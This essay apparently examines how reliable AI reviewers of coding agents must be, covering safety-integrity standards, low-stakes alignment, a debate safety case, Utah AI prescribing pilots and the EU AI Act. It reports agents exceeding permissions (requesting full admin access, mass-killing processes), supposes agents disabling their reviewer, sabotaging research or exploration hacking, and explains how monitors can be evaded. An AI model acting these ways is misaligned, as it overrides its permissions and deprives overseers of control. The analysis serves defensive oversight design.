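Engineers who build safety equipment usually work to an absolute limit on its failure rate. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four *safety integrity levels*. For systems that have to act more than once a year, level 1 allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours of operation. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows less than one per 100 million hours.

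Even if the company counts only permanent losses as dangerous failures, its single reviewer has one every 2,400 hours, about 42 times the limit for level 1. To meet that limit, the reviewer would need a miss rate below 0.24%. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take about 1,260 harmful test cases without a miss, which is feasible. Level 4 would take more than a million. Test results still wouldn't be enough to claim a level, because the standard's calculations cover random hardware failures, and for software it prescribes development methods.

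Aviation also sets a limit too low for anyone to measure. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, aircraft designers treat a catastrophic failure rate of one in a billion flight-hours as a target for their safety argument, not as a measured result. The paper proposes a stricter standard for AI, under which people should presume that any catastrophic failure rate above zero is unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. Taken literally, that would rule out nearly every reviewer, including human ones, unless "exhaustive analysis" can justify a small rate as it does for aircraft.

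A fixed limit at least doesn't get easier to meet when people perform badly. Because it counts failures per hour, a company can't meet it just by lowering the miss rate if it also multiplies the number of actions.

#### No reliance on the reviewer for irreparable harm

A company can also assume that the reviewer will sometimes miss problems and arrange its systems so that no miss causes a permanent loss. This follows from Manheim and Homewood's view that oversight meant to prevent harm needs control to back it up.

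Auto mode applies this idea in part. Anthropic made sending code or secrets outside the company one of the "hard denies", which the classifier is designed never to approve. A user who wants to do it anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This should help with the classifier's most common mistake, misreading what the user agreed to. However, the classifier still has to recognize that a command would leak data, which a firewall that blocks every unapproved address doesn't need to do.

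The drawback is that many useful actions, such as sending an email, are irreversible. A company that barred agents from all of them would lose much of the agents' usefulness, so it has to decide how large a permanent loss must be before this standard applies.

The company in the example could reasonably use different standards for different actions. Comparing the AI with human reviewers is adequate for the $10,000 misses, which happen often enough to count. For the $40 million miss, neither the company nor its reviewers have enough experience to make that comparison, so the safest policy is not to depend on either the AI or the reviewers to prevent it.

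### Low stakes and high stakes

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, has a precise definition of settings where a good average is enough. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model.

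Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, and *k* the number of decisions the system makes before it can be retrained on a mistake. Christiano's goal is for the system's total loss after *T* decisions, compared with an ideal system, to be at most proportional to ρ*k*√*T*. When the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, this bound grows only tenfold, so the bound on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. The system may do badly whenever it meets a new kind of case, but it learns, and the losses from learning eventually become small relative to the number of decisions.

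All this is reassuring only if ρ*k*, the damage possible before retraining, is small. If the company retrains its agents every week, *k*, the number of actions between retrainings, is 7 million. Even if each action could do at most $1 of damage, ρ*k* would be $7 million. So a company with many fast agents can be in a high-stakes setting even if each action looks trivial.

Christiano's argument holds only if the training signal is right. If the reviewer supplies that signal and always misses a certain kind of harm, retraining won't correct it. Mathematicians have proved the bound only for simpler models than neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. He also warns that low stakes don't guarantee safety, because a situation can deteriorate in a thousand small steps that nobody understands.

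#### A safety case that relies on an average

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's safety case relies on *debate*, a training method in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge, either a person or a model that imitates one, rewards the winner. Debate is meant to make honest answers the best way to win.

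The safety case needs four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays that well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

To support the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues put the agent in a data center with no outside connection. The agent works there for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center. The paper has to pass every debate in a series about whether it is sound before anyone uses it.

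A guarantee on the average error rate, ε, limits how many errors there are but not where they fall, so the conservative assumption is that every error is as harmful as it could be. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions before each reset and ε is 0.1%, so about 10 actions may be bad. If sabotage takes 50 bad actions, the agent can't succeed, even if it chooses the 10 to do the most damage. If one bad action is enough, the same guarantee allows about ten disasters.

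The third claim also fails when the stakes are high. Continued training corrects a mistake after it has happened, which is too late if the mistake was fatal. The developer would need assurance in advance that the system wasn't merely pretending during training and will behave the same way in new situations. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating many candidate actions before the agent carries one out, but they say this would only partly repair the fourth claim.

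They also say the argument isn't strong with current techniques. One gap is *exploration hacking*, in which a system avoids trying certain strategies in training so that training can't reinforce them. Nobody knows how to rule this out, and critics have objected that doing so in general may be nearly as hard as aligning the system. Critics also doubt that the isolation would last, because a very capable system might persuade people to relax it. One of the researchers agreed that the low-stakes claim is the weakest part of the sketch.

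Bowkis and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the debate sketch, further object in their 2026 paper that debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that might all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten studies each find a new model safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be one in 10 billion. If they all rest on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance could be about 5%. This is the problem of shared errors again, now in the evidence for the safety case. In most fields later experience would expose the mistake, but here the first sign of it might be a disaster.

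Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize AI safety cases more broadly. These mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. In industries such as UK nuclear power, which has used safety cases since 1965, engineers start writing the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not because they didn't crash in tests. This criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues' sketch than to most AI safety cases, since its argument depends on how developers train the system and where they run it.

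### Making a miss survivable

A company can move some of its own work from high stakes to low by changing what a missed action can do.

The company can make the agent's deletions reversible by moving data to storage the agent can't reach instead of erasing it, and by keeping backups under separate credentials. Separate credentials would probably have saved the backups that PocketOS lost.

Narrow permissions reduce reliance on a monitor, because an agent can't misuse access it doesn't have. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control of the cloud account before the classifier stopped it. If the agent's account had been unable to grant that role, the company wouldn't have needed the classifier to catch the attempt.

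Holding a deletion for 24 hours makes a report as good as a block, but only if somebody reads the report in time. In the earlier example, the company acted on 62% of harmful transcripts. If it acted at that rate within the delay, and independently of the first reviewer's misses, about 4 of every 10 missed deletions would still go through.

A cap on damage can help when the monitor misses something. Another of Anthropic's agents tried to kill processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. A limit of 20 such operations an hour would have contained the damage even if the classifier had missed the command. Caps also reduce Christiano's ρ*k* directly. A cap of $1,000 of damage an hour limits the agents to $168,000 a week, however many actions they take. But software that can easily count deletions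 can't always tell how much damage they do.

*The agent can't switch off the reviewer.* If an agent disables its reviewer, all its harmful actions go through until the reviewer is restored. Suppose one of the 100 harmful actions each day would turn off the reviewer for a day, and the reviewer misses that action 10% of the time. The company would then average about 18 misses a day instead of 10. Auto mode's default rules tell the classifier to block attempts to disable logging or edit the agent's own permissions, but this relies on the classifier to protect itself. It is safer to run the reviewer under an account the agent can't access, and to hold actions whenever the reviewer doesn't respond.

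Several modest measures together can prevent more permanent losses than a much better reviewer. The example started with one permanent loss every 100 days. If narrower permissions prevent 80% of those losses, and backups and delays make 95% of the rest repairable, a permanent loss happens once every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. To match that with the reviewer alone, the company would have to cut its miss rate from 10% to 0.1%. But multiplying the percentages is valid only if the measures fail independently. A stolen administrator password could defeat the permissions, backups and delays together.

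None of this helps much with leaks, which call for blocking by fixed rules or for keeping the secret away from the agent.

### Handing over in stages

A company can give an AI the role in stages. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets software from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the software prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample each week. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

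Having physicians review the first 100 prescriptions and then the next 500 is enough to reveal common errors. Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in earlier use. If physicians agree with 96 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate is probably between 90% and 98%. If they agree with 480 of the next 500, the range narrows to between 94% and 97%.

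Reviews of this size can easily miss rare errors. If the physicians found no serious error in the first 100 cases, the rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 cases without one it could be 0.6%. If the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 prescriptions, there is a 90% chance that the first stage would show none and a 55% chance that all 600 cases would show none. A weekly sample of 20 would add only about 1,000 cases in a year.

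The count also includes only errors that the physicians notice. Rare ones are easy to miss, and some show up only if someone follows up with the patient months later.

The pilot's safety therefore depends more on its restrictions than on its patient numbers. It accepts only adults without severe acne, and the software can choose only from creams and other topical treatments approved in advance. It cannot prescribe oral isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. A wrong cream usually does harm slowly, so a physician who notices the mistake a day later can still correct it. If Utah later extended the software to oral drugs, this pilot's results would be weak evidence that doing so was safe.

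An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions, sets its threshold separately for each class of drugs, so good results with one class can't offset bad results with another. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class, and later a random sample of about 10%. If they find no errors in the first 250, the upper bound on the error rate for that class is 1.2%. Even so, Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) reports that Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state in April to suspend the pilot, in a letter signed by 11 of the board's 14 members.

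### What the law requires

Articles 14 and 15 of the EU's AI Act set requirements for *high-risk* systems. These include AI used in hiring, education and the safety of critical infrastructure, as well as many medical devices. The requirements will usually cover software that reads mammograms, but usually not an AI that reviews ordinary programming agents.

Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

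Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security throughout their life, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions. The article sets no maximum error rate, so a reviewer in this category that misses 10% of harmful cases could be legal in one job and not in another.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the date these articles start to apply to the listed uses, and August 2, 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to as late as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Companies should check which date is in force for their kind of system before planning around it.

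Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, objects that human oversight laws require a person to be present without ensuring that the person can do the job. Someone who can't realistically catch the errors becomes a "liability sponge", taking the blame for a badly designed system.

Where no specific law applies, a court may ask whether the company was negligent. Htin uses a formula associated with the American judge Learned Hand, under which a company is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm times its size. In the running example, the second checker prevents about 5.5 misses a day, which would have cost about $275,000. If running it costs one cent per action, or $10,000 a day, leaving it out looks negligent. Real cases are seldom this clear, because the probability is usually unknown and the price of checking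 something that people can't see for themselves is hard to estimate.

An AI may also need permission from more than one authority. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules for a pilot but not federal rules, which leaves open whether Nolla Health's software is a medical device that needs federal approval.

### When to measure again or withdraw the AI

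The company should write down in advance which results would make it remeasure or remove the reviewer, because a limit set beforehand is harder to explain away. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* cites the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which went ahead after people had, over a long period, come to treat warning signs as normal.

For example, the company could plant 100 harmful test cases among the reviewer's inputs every week. At a miss rate of 10%, it would expect 10 misses. If it investigates whenever there are 17 or more, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once a year. If the true miss rate doubles to 20%, the company has an 81% chance of finding out in the first week. The company needs to replace the planted cases regularly.

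The number of alarms is another useful signal, and it takes no extra work to collect. If the reviewer normally flags about 4,090 actions a day and suddenly flags 2,000, the agents may have improved, or the reviewer may have stopped recognizing something. The company should measure again in either case. It should also measure again when agents get new tools or permissions, when someone publishes a way to get past the reviewer, or when a complaint reveals that the reviewer cleared a harmful action.

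Some events justify withdrawing the reviewer without waiting for a new measurement. One is a permanent loss that the backups and permissions should have made impossible, because the company tolerated misses only on the assumption that those safeguards worked. Another is evidence that an agent has tampered with the reviewer or can reliably get past it. The miss rate was measured on ordinary cases, so it no longer applies once an agent is selecting the cases that the reviewer gets wrong.

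Withdrawing the reviewer is safe only if another safeguard replaces it. If the company in the example switched it off without restricting the agents, 100 harmful actions a day would get through instead of 10. Handing all the approvals to tired people might be little better. When the company switches off the reviewer, it should also remove the agents' most dangerous permissions and leave them only work that it can undo or that its people have time to check.
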